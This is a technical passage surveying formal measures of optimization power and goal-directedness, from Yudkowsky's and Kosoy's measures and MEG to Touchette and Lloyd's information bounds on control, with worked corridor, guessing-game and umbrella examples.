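They also required, informally, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it should provide information that expected utility does not.

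Yudkowsky's measure satisfies three of the six properties. It is not continuous, because a tiny change in utility that makes two outcomes equally good can suddenly enlarge the target. It is also zero only for an action that always produces the worst outcome, so the random policy in the corridor scores above zero even when it is also the default. With the 4-step limit, it scores 4 bits in one run out of sixteen, an average of 0.25. A better action can also score lower. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that always yields 3 scores 0.58 bits, while a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 4 scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is only 2.

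MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that only one kind of measure satisfies all six requirements. By the requirement about averages, the score must be the expected value of some number v(x) attached to each outcome. Because a higher expected utility has to mean a higher score, v must rank all gambles exactly as u does. A classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that v is u multiplied by some positive number α, plus a constant. Since the score is zero when the expected utility doesn't change, the constant must cancel the default's expected utility. This leaves

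OP = α (E_q[u] − E_p[u])

where E_q and E_p are expected values under the action and under the default, and α fixes the unit. The requirements about scaling determine only how α must respond to a change in the scale of u.

So the measure is the gain in expected utility, in some chosen unit. In the corridor, if the unit is the difference in utility between arriving and not arriving, "always right" scores 15/16 with the 4-step limit, 3/4 with the 8-step limit and 0 without a limit. These scores are the amounts by which its success rate exceeds the random policy's, which an experimenter could measure without any theory of optimization.

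This is an impossibility result only if such a measure fails the informal requirement. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call it only "moderately strong evidence" against finding an interesting measure that meets the other six, because α may depend on p in complicated ways and a clever choice might still produce something new. They also consider that the search may have been misguided, since a utility function may already be the right measure of optimization.

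### Least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested dropping the requirement about averages. He proposed measuring how far an action moves the world from its default, and giving credit for only as much of this disturbance as the result required. A robot that tidies a room and also shuffles the books causes more disturbance than one that only tidies, but if nobody cares about the order of the books, both get the same credit.

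As a measure of disturbance, Garrabrant's proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D(p‖r) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/r(x))

If the action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest D(p‖r) among all distributions r with at least as much expected utility as q. If the action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest divergence from q needed to get back to the default's expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel showed that this combined measure satisfies the other five formal requirements.

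In the corridor with the 4-step limit, the checkpoint that arrives in 66 per cent of runs scores 1.14 bits by this measure. "Always right" scores infinity, because the divergence is infinite when an outcome that is possible under the default, here failure, has zero probability under the trained policy. Any policy that is certain to achieve the best outcome also scores infinity, unless the default was certain to achieve it too. Swapping the two distributions would give "always right" exactly 4 bits.

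### Comparing whole policies

All these measures rank outcomes. Vanessa Kosoy, who also reviewed Flint's essay, ranks policies instead. Her measure is based on the chance that a policy π′, drawn at random from a prior distribution over policies, would do at least as well as the policy π under study:

g(π) = −log₂ P(E[U(π′)] ≥ E[U(π)])

Here U is the utility function, and the expected values are taken over the environments the policy might face. If actions don't affect the utility, every policy does equally well and g is zero.

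In the corridor, the result depends strongly on how one draws the policies. If each draw is a fixed sequence of moves, "always right" gets 4 bits under the 4-step limit and 2 under the 8-step limit, as it did by Yudkowsky's measure. If each draw is one of the untrained networks described earlier, it gets 4 bits even without a limit, because only one in sixteen of those networks ever arrives. If each draw is a policy with its own fixed probability of moving right, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, "always right" gets no bits without a limit, but infinitely many under any time limit, because the chance of drawing another policy that is certain to arrive in time is zero.

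Kosoy uses a prior that favours simple policies. A policy's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and its prior probability is about 2 to the power of minus its complexity. A policy drawn from this prior could be the very policy being scored, so the chance of doing at least as well is no smaller than that policy's prior probability, and g cannot be much larger than its complexity. A policy can therefore get many bits only if no simple policy does as well. "Always right" has a short program, so it gets only a few bits, even when the goal is 100 cells away. A bottle cap gets hardly any for the same reason.

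The score of the Go player with Shin Jinseo behind him depends on which environments we use. In the actual room, Shin takes over from almost any randomly drawn policy, so most of them do about as well as the player and his score is near zero. If we instead take expected values over the situations the player believes he might be in, Shin is almost never there, so few random policies match the player and his score is higher. Calculating this second score requires specifying the player's beliefs, as in the earlier discussion of his case.

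So far the utility function has been fixed. If it isn't, any policy is perfect for some goal. Kosoy's version for unknown goals starts with the complexity that another policy would need to do as well, and subtracts the complexity of the utility function and the beliefs. A utility function that merely copies the policy is about as complex as the policy, so almost nothing remains. If complexity means only length, a chess program also scores low, because a program that searches every line of play to the end would play perfectly and is hardly longer than the rules and goal of chess. Another of Kosoy's definitions also counts computing time and memory, so exhaustive search no longer counts as simple. A chess program can then score high if every program that plays as well needs much more length, time or memory than the rules and goal do. Her measure is hard to apply because no general procedure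 can compute the length of the shortest program, and she left open how hard it would be to evaluate the version that counts computing time.

### Predicting a policy's actions from its goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which can be computed for small environments. The measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG is how much better we predict a policy's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming all actions are equally likely.

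The calculation first needs a prediction of what such a policy would do. Not every policy with a goal is competent, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy can attain. For each level, they take the most random policy that attains it, which avoids any assumption beyond the level of success. In an environment with known transition probabilities, these policies form a family with a single parameter β:

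π_β(a|s) is proportional to exp(β Q_β(s,a))

where Q_β(s,a) is the long-run value of action a in state s, including a bonus for keeping later choices random. At β = 0, the policy is completely random. As β grows, it comes closer to the best policy, and with negative β it tends towards the worst.

MEG uses whichever β predicts the actual policy π best:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

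The sum runs over the steps of an episode, the expected value over episodes under π, and n is the number of available actions.

As an example, MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and runs towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also has the mouse running towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires e^(2β) = 4, or β = 0.69. Using logarithms to base 2, the average log-probability of the mouse's actual choice is

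0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72

Uniform guessing gives −1, so MEG is 0.28 bits. The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away also scores 1 bit, because a strong aversion to cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give negative scores to policies that do worse than random.

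Fitting β also keeps MEG from depending on the units of utility. If all the utilities double, the fitted β halves, so the predictions and MEG stay the same. With β fixed at 1, the cheese-loving mouse would appear more goal-directed if the cheese had a utility of 2 instead of 1.

### Four measures on one corridor

For "always right", MEG gives the same results as Yudkowsky's measure with the random policy as default. With the 8-step limit, 64 of the 256 sequences of moves reach the goal. The most random policy that is certain to arrive chooses each of these 64 equally often, so it gives the trained policy's sequence a probability of 1/64, compared with 1/256 for uniform guessing. The ratio is 4, or 2 bits. The same calculation gives 4 bits with the 4-step limit, and only 0.01 bits with a 78-step limit, where the random policy arrives in 99 per cent of runs.

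The measures differ for policies that do not always succeed. The table gives the results for the 4-step limit, with the random policy as the default.

| Policy | Lead in success rate | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged | Garrabrant's measure | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94 points | 4 bits | infinite | 4 bits |
| Checkpoint (right nine times in ten) | 59 points | 2.62 bits | 1.14 bits | 1.73 bits |
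| Random | 0 | 0.25 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | −6 points | 0 | −0.09 bits | 0.09 bits |

Yudkowsky's measure gives the checkpoint 4 bits for each successful run and zero for each of the others, then averages over all runs. MEG is lower because the checkpoint's occasional failures also make its actions harder to predict from the goal. "Always left" has a small positive MEG because never arriving is evidence of avoiding the goal, but the evidence is weak because fifteen out of sixteen random walkers don't arrive in time either.

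The "Always right" policy would have the same values in every column even if it had to observe its position before each move. The number of bits therefore doesn't show how much of the result required feedback.

### Actions that cannot affect the outcome

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG stays the same under the change of scale described above and when a constant is added to the utilities. They also proved that MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions, and that the score is zero for the uniformly random policy and reaches the maximum for a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst.

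MEG is zero if a policy's actions cannot affect the utility, and this is its most important property for dividing credit. In that case, every policy has the same expected utility, so there is only one attainable level. The most random policy at that level is the uniform one, which predicts no better than uniform guessing, so MEG is zero.

Suppose a policy attached to the ball in the valley presses "left" at every step, and the button isn't connected to anything. The policy is perfectly predictable and the ball always reaches the bottom, but the policy's MEG for reaching the bottom is zero, because that goal gives no reason to press "left" rather than "right".

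The proof covers only actions that have no effect. A policy's actions may have a large effect even though the environment would reach the goal without the policy, as with the Go player. A player who chooses moves at random brings in Shin and wins more often than the actual player does. With winning as the utility, the best-fitting β is therefore negative, and MEG treats the actual player as trying to lose. As with Kosoy's measure, the mistake comes from evaluating him in an environment he doesn't know he is in.

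A MEG of zero also doesn't prove that a policy has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal, and an easy task provides little evidence. When it is 20 °C outdoors, we learn almost nothing about whether the thermostat works by watching the room's temperature.

### A walk beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind moves the agent one square further up than its action would. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

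One experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to as many as four in each direction along the grid's top row and last column. The agent always followed the best policy. The table gives MEG in natural units, and dividing by 0.69 converts them to bits. The "known goal" column uses the actual reward. The table's last column uses the result of a search for the utility function over states that best predicted the agent's actions.

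| Length of goal region | MEG, known goal | MEG, goal found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper reports that MEG for the known goal fell as the task became easier, and it did fall by about half overall, though it rose slightly at the last step. The explanation for the overall drop is similar to the one for longer time limits in the corridor. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a policy pursues the goal.

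The search found a goal that predicts the agent's behaviour more precisely than the real reward does. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the enlarged region, and the search found a utility function that rewards only those squares. A high score in the last column therefore means that some goal predicts the policy well, but not necessarily the one its designers rewarded. The search can also stop at a utility function that isn't the best one, so MacDermott and colleagues describe its results as lower bounds. With a single goal square, for example, it found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 that the true reward achieves.

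In the other experiment, the agent followed the best policy but took a random action with a fixed probability. MEG for the known goal was 37.8 with no random actions, 2.4 with random actions in 10 per cent of steps, and 0.2 at 50 per cent. The sharp initial fall is probably due to the cliff. A β high enough to predict that the agent follows the best path so consistently also predicts that it almost never steps towards a large penalty, so no single β fits both the best actions and the random ones. A utility function found by search predicted the policy with 10 per cent random actions much better, with a MEG of 26.1. A policy that otherwise acts perfectly can therefore have low MEG for a stated goal because of a few mistakes that risk a large penalty.

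### Choosing what to measure

MEG depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions that policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. If the analyst leaves out the variable that the policy optimizes, the score may be misleadingly low.

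A theorem in their paper limits how far ahead an analyst must look. If a policy affects a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG for the intermediate state is at least as high as its MEG for the distant outcome, provided the analyst allows every possible utility function over each. An agent with a plan for next week therefore also appears goal-directed towards tomorrow's state, so high MEG for an intermediate state doesn't show that the policy values that state for its own sake.

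Two nearly identical policies can also have very different MEG scores. If they differ only in their first move, and that move leads them into different parts of the environment, their scores depend on their behaviour in different states. To compute MEG, the analyst needs more than recorded behaviour and must either run other policies in the environment or know its transition probabilities. This is for much the same reason that an analyst can't separate policy from environment using only a record of states.

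*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. MEG partly supports this view, because its score depends on the analyst's choices. But once the analyst has fixed the environment, the available actions and the utility function, another analyst can reproduce the score.

### Scores for language models

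MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG only for small grids and left larger experiments to future work. Later studies of language models use simpler scores. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on tasks such as building towers from blocks, with a score of 0 for random performance and 1 for the best performance the model's own abilities allow. This works much like the normalised Atari score, with the model's full ability in place of the human player's performance.

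A model that measures blocks inaccurately cannot build the best tower, but it can still get a new score of 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow. Its optimization power would reflect only the tower it built. To calculate the new score, the experimenters have to measure the relevant abilities separately, and a score above 1 means that they underestimated those abilities.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves in grid worlds with those of the best policy. Accuracy, the share of its moves that are optimal, fell as the grids became larger and more crowded with obstacles. The model's behaviour was also less stable further from the goal. Like a success rate, accuracy needs a random baseline. In a grid without obstacles, if the goal is in a different row and column, two of the four possible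 moves are optimal, so a random walker chooses an optimal move half the time.

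## When does success prove that the policy uses information?

"Always right" crosses the corridor without using the state. On some tasks, though, every blind policy does badly, so success is evidence that the policy's actions depend on the state. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a lower bound on the information such a policy needs. They define success as how much the policy narrows the range of possible final states, measured by entropy.

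### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If N states are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so it takes 5 bits, or five well-chosen yes-or-no questions, to identify one of 32 equally likely states. In general, if state x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A system that converges loses entropy. The twelve boats in the canal start with log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits of entropy and have none once they are in the net. If X is the starting state and Y the final state, the entropy removed is ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). Unlike optimization power, it doesn't depend on which outcomes anyone prefers, so a net in the wrong part of the canal removes just as much entropy.

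Mutual information measures how much one learns about the starting state X from the policy's action A:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. A blind policy's action reveals nothing about the state, so I(X;A) is zero. A thermostat's action reveals whether the room is below 20 °C. If the room is equally likely to be above or below, the action carries 1 bit of information about the temperature, even if the thermometer measures to a hundredth of a degree.

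### A guessing game with five bits

A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. A player also enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible.

A blind player can do no better than to enter the same string every time, for example 11111. The output is then never 11111, is 00000 in two cases out of 32, and is each of the other 30 strings in one case out of 32. Its entropy is

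(2/32) log₂ 16 + 30 × (1/32) log₂ 32 = 4.94 bits

A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones.

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits |
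| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 bits |

The mutual information in bits equals the number of digits seen, because the entered string reveals exactly those digits. Each further digit removes more entropy than the one before. The fifth removes a further 2.83 bits, so one bit of information can remove more than one bit of entropy.

### The theorem and its proof

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is

ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A)

where B is the most entropy that any blind policy can remove in the same environment, from any starting distribution. A policy that removes more than B must therefore have at least ΔH − B bits of mutual information with the starting state. Touchette and Lloyd call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game", since each bit gathered buys at most one bit beyond B.

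Their first proof relied on the conservation of entropy in a closed physical system. A later proof, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004), needs only a few steps:

1. Sort all runs by the action the policy took. Among the runs with action a, the starting states have some distribution p(x|a), which is usually narrower than the original one.
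2. Within that group the action never varies. The results are the same as those of a blind policy that always takes action a and starts from p(x|a). By the definition of B, the entropy removed within the group is at most B.
3. Averaging over the groups gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
4. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Together with step 3, this gives H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
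5. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives ΔH ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B. The first two terms on the right are the mutual information.

In the guessing game, B is 1 bit. If the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who always enters 11111 reduces the entropy from 1 bit to zero. No blind player can remove more than 1 bit, because each entry merges only one string with 00000 and leaves the others distinct.

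The player who sees all five digits removes 5 bits, so the theorem shows that this player uses at least 4 bits of information. The true amount is 5. For the player who sees four digits, the theorem shows at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits, and the true amount is 4. For players who see three or fewer, it doesn't show that they use any information.

Much of the shortfall for the four-digit player comes from step 4. The output has 2.83 bits of entropy over all games, but only 0.94 on average once the entry is known. An analyst who recorded the entries could use 0.94 instead and certify 3.06 bits. An analyst who recorded only outcomes can still improve the bound by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the four-digit player always matches and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which certifies 3 bits. Testing a policy from several starting distributions is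 therefore worthwhile.

### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The inequality would be false if it compared a policy with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution, though that comparison would be simpler. Suppose that a wrong entry makes the computer output a random string other than 00000, and that the computer picks either 01111 or 11111 with equal chances. A player who sees the first digit gets 1 bit of information and always matches, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind player guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. The informed player therefore ends with 3.48 bits less entropy than the blind player, using only 1 bit of information.

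With the maximum taken over all starting distributions, B is zero in this game. A blind player who already knows the string can match it, but then there is no entropy left to remove. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0 + 1, which holds with equality. The proof needs this maximum because step 2 treats each group of runs as a blind policy with its own starting distribution. Touchette and Lloyd call each of these "a legitimate input distribution".

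### Information that goes to waste

By the theorem, a policy needs information to remove more than B bits of entropy, but having information doesn't guarantee that it removes any. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of mutual information with the string, but never matches it and removes no entropy. A policy can also have high mutual information if it presses disconnected buttons in a pattern that depends on the state.

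A less contrived case is a controller that measures a system's distance from its target with a noisy sensor, then moves the system back. Suppose that the position and the sensor's error both follow normal distributions with the same variance. The measurement then carries half a bit of information about the position. If the controller moves the system back by the full measurement, the remaining distance is the sensor's error, so the controller removes no entropy. Touchette and Lloyd calculate the best correction, which here is half the measurement. It removes half a bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. Both controllers have the same information, but the first gives the measurement too much weight.

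### Environments that spread states apart

The theorem certifies most where every available action increases uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a standard model of chaos in which a number between 0 and 1 changes at each step by the rule

x′ = r x (1 − x)

With r = 3.7825, a starting value of about 0.7355 stays fixed, but nearby values move away from it. The controller must hold x near this point by making small changes to r whenever x comes close. Around the point, the gap between two nearby values grows by a factor of about 1.78 per step, whatever small change the controller makes. If the controller can't observe x, entropy therefore rises by at least about log₂ 1.78 = 0.83 bits per step, so B is negative. To hold x in place, the policy needs at least 0.83 bits of new information per step.

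Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller of this kind. They switched it on at step 50, and it held x near the point until they switched it off at step 150, when the wandering immediately resumed. Here a record of the states, together with knowledge of the map, is good evidence that the controller was using observations.

### Environments with a trap

If some fixed sequence of actions leads from every starting state to the same final state, such as an absorbing state, a blind policy can remove all of the entropy. No policy can remove more, so ΔH never exceeds B, and the theorem can't be used to show that a policy uses information, however much the policy observes.

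The theorem covers a single step, but in a deterministic environment we can treat a sequence of moves as one action. In the five-cell corridor with its absorbing goal in cell 4, four moves to the right bring a walker from any cell to the goal. B is then log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the maximum entropy for five cells. A trained policy that observes its position before each move also removes at most 2.32 bits.

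The trap can be a state other than the target. If the motor stays off, a pendulum with friction in its hinge ends up hanging straight down, wherever it starts. Given enough time, doing nothing therefore removes all the entropy at any finite precision. A policy that balances the same pendulum upright can't remove more, because hanging and balancing are each a single state. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this policy uses any information, even though the upright position is unstable and holding it requires constant correction.

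The large baseline can also hide a need for information that we can prove another way. In the earlier corridor, the policy starts at either end and has two moves to reach the absorbing goal in cell 2. A policy that sees its position always arrives and removes 1 bit, while every blind policy fails at least half the time. But moving right twice leads from cells 0, 1 and 2 to cell 2, so B is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and the difference 1 − 1.58 is negative.

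In this case the baseline can be tightened. The starting distributions in step 2 contain only states from which the policy actually starts, so the maximum only has to cover distributions over those states. If a walker starts only in cell 0 or cell 4, no blind sequence of two moves merges the starts, so the restricted B is zero and the theorem certifies 1 bit. The restriction doesn't help in the corridor with the goal in cell 4 or with the pendulum, because there a blind policy merges all the starts that occur.

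### How much can one observed bit unlock?

John Wentworth conjectured that a system can gain at most one bit of optimization from observing one bit. To measure optimization, he imagines giving the system a random goal and counts how many bits about that goal an observer could recover from the outcome. This measures how many different outcomes the system can bring about on demand, not how far it narrows the possible outcomes.

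The conjecture holds in a simple case. Let the outcome be 1 if the action differs from a random bit, and 0 if they are equal. A blind system, which can't see the bit, produces 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever it does, so the outcome gives no information about its goal. A system that sees the bit can choose the outcome, so the outcome can carry 1 bit of information about its goal.

A password lock is a counterexample to this claim. Suppose the system submits a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and zero otherwise. A system that has not seen the password guesses right once in 2⁵⁰ attempts on average, so it transmits about a billionth of a bit per attempt. A system that has seen the password transmits about a million bits, or about 20,000 for each of the 50 bits it observed.

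The lock doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose that the password protects a memory holding a million random bits, and that the right guess lets the system overwrite them with zeros. A policy that observes the 50-bit password can then remove a million bits of entropy, while a blind policy facing a random password removes almost none. But B also covers starting distributions in which the password is always the same and only the memory varies, and there a blind policy can remove a million bits too. The theorem's limit of one extra bit of entropy removed per bit of information applies only relative to B. Relative to the best blind policy for the actual starting distribution, 50 bits of information let the policy remove about a million more bits of entropy.

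### Distance to a goal

A generalisation that came out of a Dovetail research fellowship in August 2026 replaces entropy with distance to a goal. The goal is a distribution g(y|x), which gives the desired probability of each outcome y from starting state x. A policy's loss is the average over starting states of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this goal to the actual outcomes:

L(π) = E [ Σ_y g(y|x) ln ( g(y|x) / P_π(y|x) ) ]

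Here P_π(y|x) is the probability of outcome y from x under the policy. If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss is the average of −ln(chance of success from x).

Many goals are single outcomes, but some require a mix of outcomes. A good poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit a player who always makes the same choice. An entropy measure would nonetheless give a better score to the predictable player.

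The new baseline is a "blurred" version of the policy itself. It takes each action as often as the original does overall, but without regard to the starting state. A policy that takes an umbrella exactly when it rains, in a place where it rains on half of all days, becomes one that takes an umbrella on half of all days at random. The theorem is

L(blurred π) ≤ L(π) + I(X;A) + c√L(π)

The last term is the correction term, which has no counterpart in Touchette and Lloyd's inequality. It is proportional to the square root of the policy's loss and disappears when the policy meets its goal exactly. The factor c depends on the starting distribution, and with natural logarithms one valid choice is

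c = 2√2/e + √( ½ E[ln²(1/p(x))] )

We subtract the policy's loss and the correction from the blurred policy's loss to find how much information the policy must have. The blurred policy is blind, so its loss is at least that of the best blind policy. If we don't know how often the policy takes each action, we can therefore use the best blind policy's loss instead, though this gives a weaker bound.

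In the umbrella example, the agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. Rain and sun are equally likely. The agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella in rain or without one in sun, and the goal is to succeed every time. Suppose the agent succeeds on 99 per cent of rainy days and 99 per cent of sunny days.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does not prove that the policy uses information here. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the outcome has 0.08 bits, so the agent removes 0.92 bits. But a blind policy of always staying at home removes the full bit, because it always fails and its outcome therefore has no entropy.

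By the new measure, staying at home has infinite loss, because it never succeeds. The best blind policy goes out every day and tosses a coin to decide about the umbrella. It succeeds half the time in either weather, so its loss is ln 2 = 0.693. The agent's own loss is −ln 0.99 = 0.010. With two equally likely kinds of weather, c is 1.53, and the correction is 1.53 × √0.010 = 0.153. The agent's actions must therefore carry at least

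0.693 − 0.010 − 0.153 = 0.530

in natural units, or 0.76 bits. An agent that misreads the weather on one day in a hundred, and otherwise equips itself correctly, has 0.92 bits.

The correction grows quickly as the policy gets worse, so the bound is most useful for policies that almost always succeed. With this value of c, the bound cannot show that an agent uses any information if the agent succeeds on fewer than about 87 per cent of days. Yet an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of days in either weather needs at least 0.28 bits of information.

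In the corridor with the goal in cell 2 and a limit of two moves, the policy that sees its position has no loss, and the best blind policy tosses a coin between the two directions. The new bound gives exactly 1 bit (ln 2 nats) without restricting the starting states. With a limit of four, a blind sequence of moves always reaches the goal, so the best blind loss and the bound are both zero. A trap at the goal still removes the evidence that the policy uses information, but a trap anywhere else no longer does.

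The best blind loss is also easier to compute than B, because the starting distribution is fixed. A simple algorithm starts with all actions equally likely. In each round, it multiplies each action's probability by a factor that is larger for actions that lead to outcomes the current mixture produces too rarely. If every desired outcome is possible, the loss after t rounds is within ln(number of actions)/t of the minimum.

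Suppose a program has to label pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. It can answer "cat", answer "dog", or copy an existing label that is right 95 per cent of the time. The algorithm multiplies the odds of copying, relative to answering "cat", by 1.9 in each round. After ten rounds it copies 99.7 per cent of the time, and its success rate is close to the best that a blind policy can achieve. Whoever wrote the labels had already done most of the work. The remaining loss is only −ln 0.95, so the bound shows only that a program that never makes a mistake uses at least 0.07 bits of information. Such a program must tell cats from dogs by itself, which takes 1 bit, so a low bound doesn't mean that the policy uses little information.

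The blurred policy may also leave part of the observation unblurred. For a walking robot, one could blur only the camera image and keep the joint angles. The theorem then bounds the information the actions carry about the image beyond what the joint angles provide, with c adjusted accordingly.

### Information about how the environment works

These bounds concern information about the starting state. A policy can also carry information, possibly acquired in training, about the environment's transition probabilities. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures this information for policies that maximize reward over many steps. The paper contrasts this with Touchette and Lloyd's setting, which covers only entropy reduction over a single step.

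They consider an environment with n states and m actions whose transition probabilities are completely unknown, with all possible combinations equally likely. The policy observes the state, has no memory and always takes the same action in a given state. There are mⁿ such policies. If someone reveals which of them is best for a given reward, one learns exactly

n log₂ m bits

about the environment. With five states and two actions, that is 5 bits. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same everywhere, whether one adds up rewards over a fixed time, discounts later ones or takes a long-run average. (If only one step counts, every state must also be a possible start.)

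The proof divides the space of possible environments according to which policy is best. For any two policies, we can swap the transition probabilities of the two actions they choose in each state where they differ. This turns every environment where the first policy is best into one where the second is best, without changing volumes, so each policy is best in an equal share of the space. Harwood and colleagues also prove that ties have probability zero. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the environment down to one of mⁿ equal parts, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

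The count is the same for every policy, including one that takes the same action in every state. Learning that this policy is best in an environment with five states and two actions also gives 5 bits of information about the transition probabilities, even though its actions have no mutual information with the current state. Erdmann and Mason's tray-tilting robot used knowledge of the part and the tray without sensing either. A policy can therefore succeed because of information about the environment without using feedback.

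The result has little bearing on environments that converge by themselves, because an absorbing state requires some transition probabilities to be exactly zero, and such environments have probability zero under the assumed distribution. If a policy's actions have no effect, as with the ball in the valley, every policy is optimal, so we learn nothing about a trained policy from knowing that it is optimal. The proof also covers only perfectly optimal policies, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal one must contain.

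## Is it the policy that corrects disturbances?

Suppose a robot stands beside the ball in Flint's valley, with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. Gravity and friction bring it there anyway, and if someone pushes it back up the slope, it rolls down again with or without the robot. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint tells the two systems apart by putting a barrier across the slope. The ball comes to rest against the barrier unless there is a robot capable enough to move it over.

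A disturbance can therefore show that a policy corrects errors only if the environment alone would not have removed the disturbance's effect as quickly. The barrier meets this condition and so tests the robot, whereas pushing the ball tests only the valley. The earlier replay of the thermostat's switching fits this rule, since it worked from a different starting temperature but failed when the weather outdoors was colder.

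The robot also adds weaknesses. Flint notes that flipping a single bit in its memory may disable it, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling. If an experimenter chose disturbances at random and most of them hit the robot's circuits, the ball might reach the bottom of the valley more reliably without the robot. A claim that a system is robust therefore has to specify which disturbances it is robust to.

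A robot can get the ball past the barrier without detecting the barrier. For example, a machine could scoop up whatever lies on the slope and carry it to the bottom in the same fixed pattern every time. To find out whether the robot reacts to the barrier, we have to compare its performance with how it does when it repeats the movements it would have made without the barrier.

### Brief pushes and lasting loads

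A system without a controller can still return to its earlier state after a disturbance. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) compares a bathtub with the Watt governor, which regulates steam engines. In a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, deeper water presses harder on the drain and flows out faster, so the depth returns to its earlier level after someone tips in a bucket of water. The governor has two weighted arms on a spindle that turns with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Weinberger argues that negative feedback alone doesn't distinguish the governor from the bathtub, since both systems use it.

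In his account, the governor matches the supply of steam to the load, so the engine's speed changes only slightly when, for example, workers connect another loom. Nothing regulates the bathtub's depth in this way. If someone opens the tap further, the water rises until the outflow matches the new inflow, and it stays at that level.

Weinberger adds that the governor can't work if someone holds the engine's speed fixed, because the arms then have no change to respond to. An experimenter should therefore disturb the speed or the load and then leave the speed free to change.

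### Freezing the response

In 2022 and 2023, J Bostock, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, developed a measure of how strongly one part of a system corrects disturbances in another. It compares three runs:

1. The original run, without a disturbance.
2. A run with a slight change to one variable early on, in which the policy responds as usual.
3. A run with the same change, in which the policy's actions are copied from the original run.

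The third run is an action replay, so "frozen" here refers to the actions and not to the network's weights. At some later time, we measure how far a chosen variable in each disturbed run differs from its value in the original run. The score is

Op = −ln (difference with the policy responding / difference with the actions frozen)

in the limit of a very small change. If the policy removes part of the disturbance that would otherwise have remained, the ratio is below one and the score is positive.

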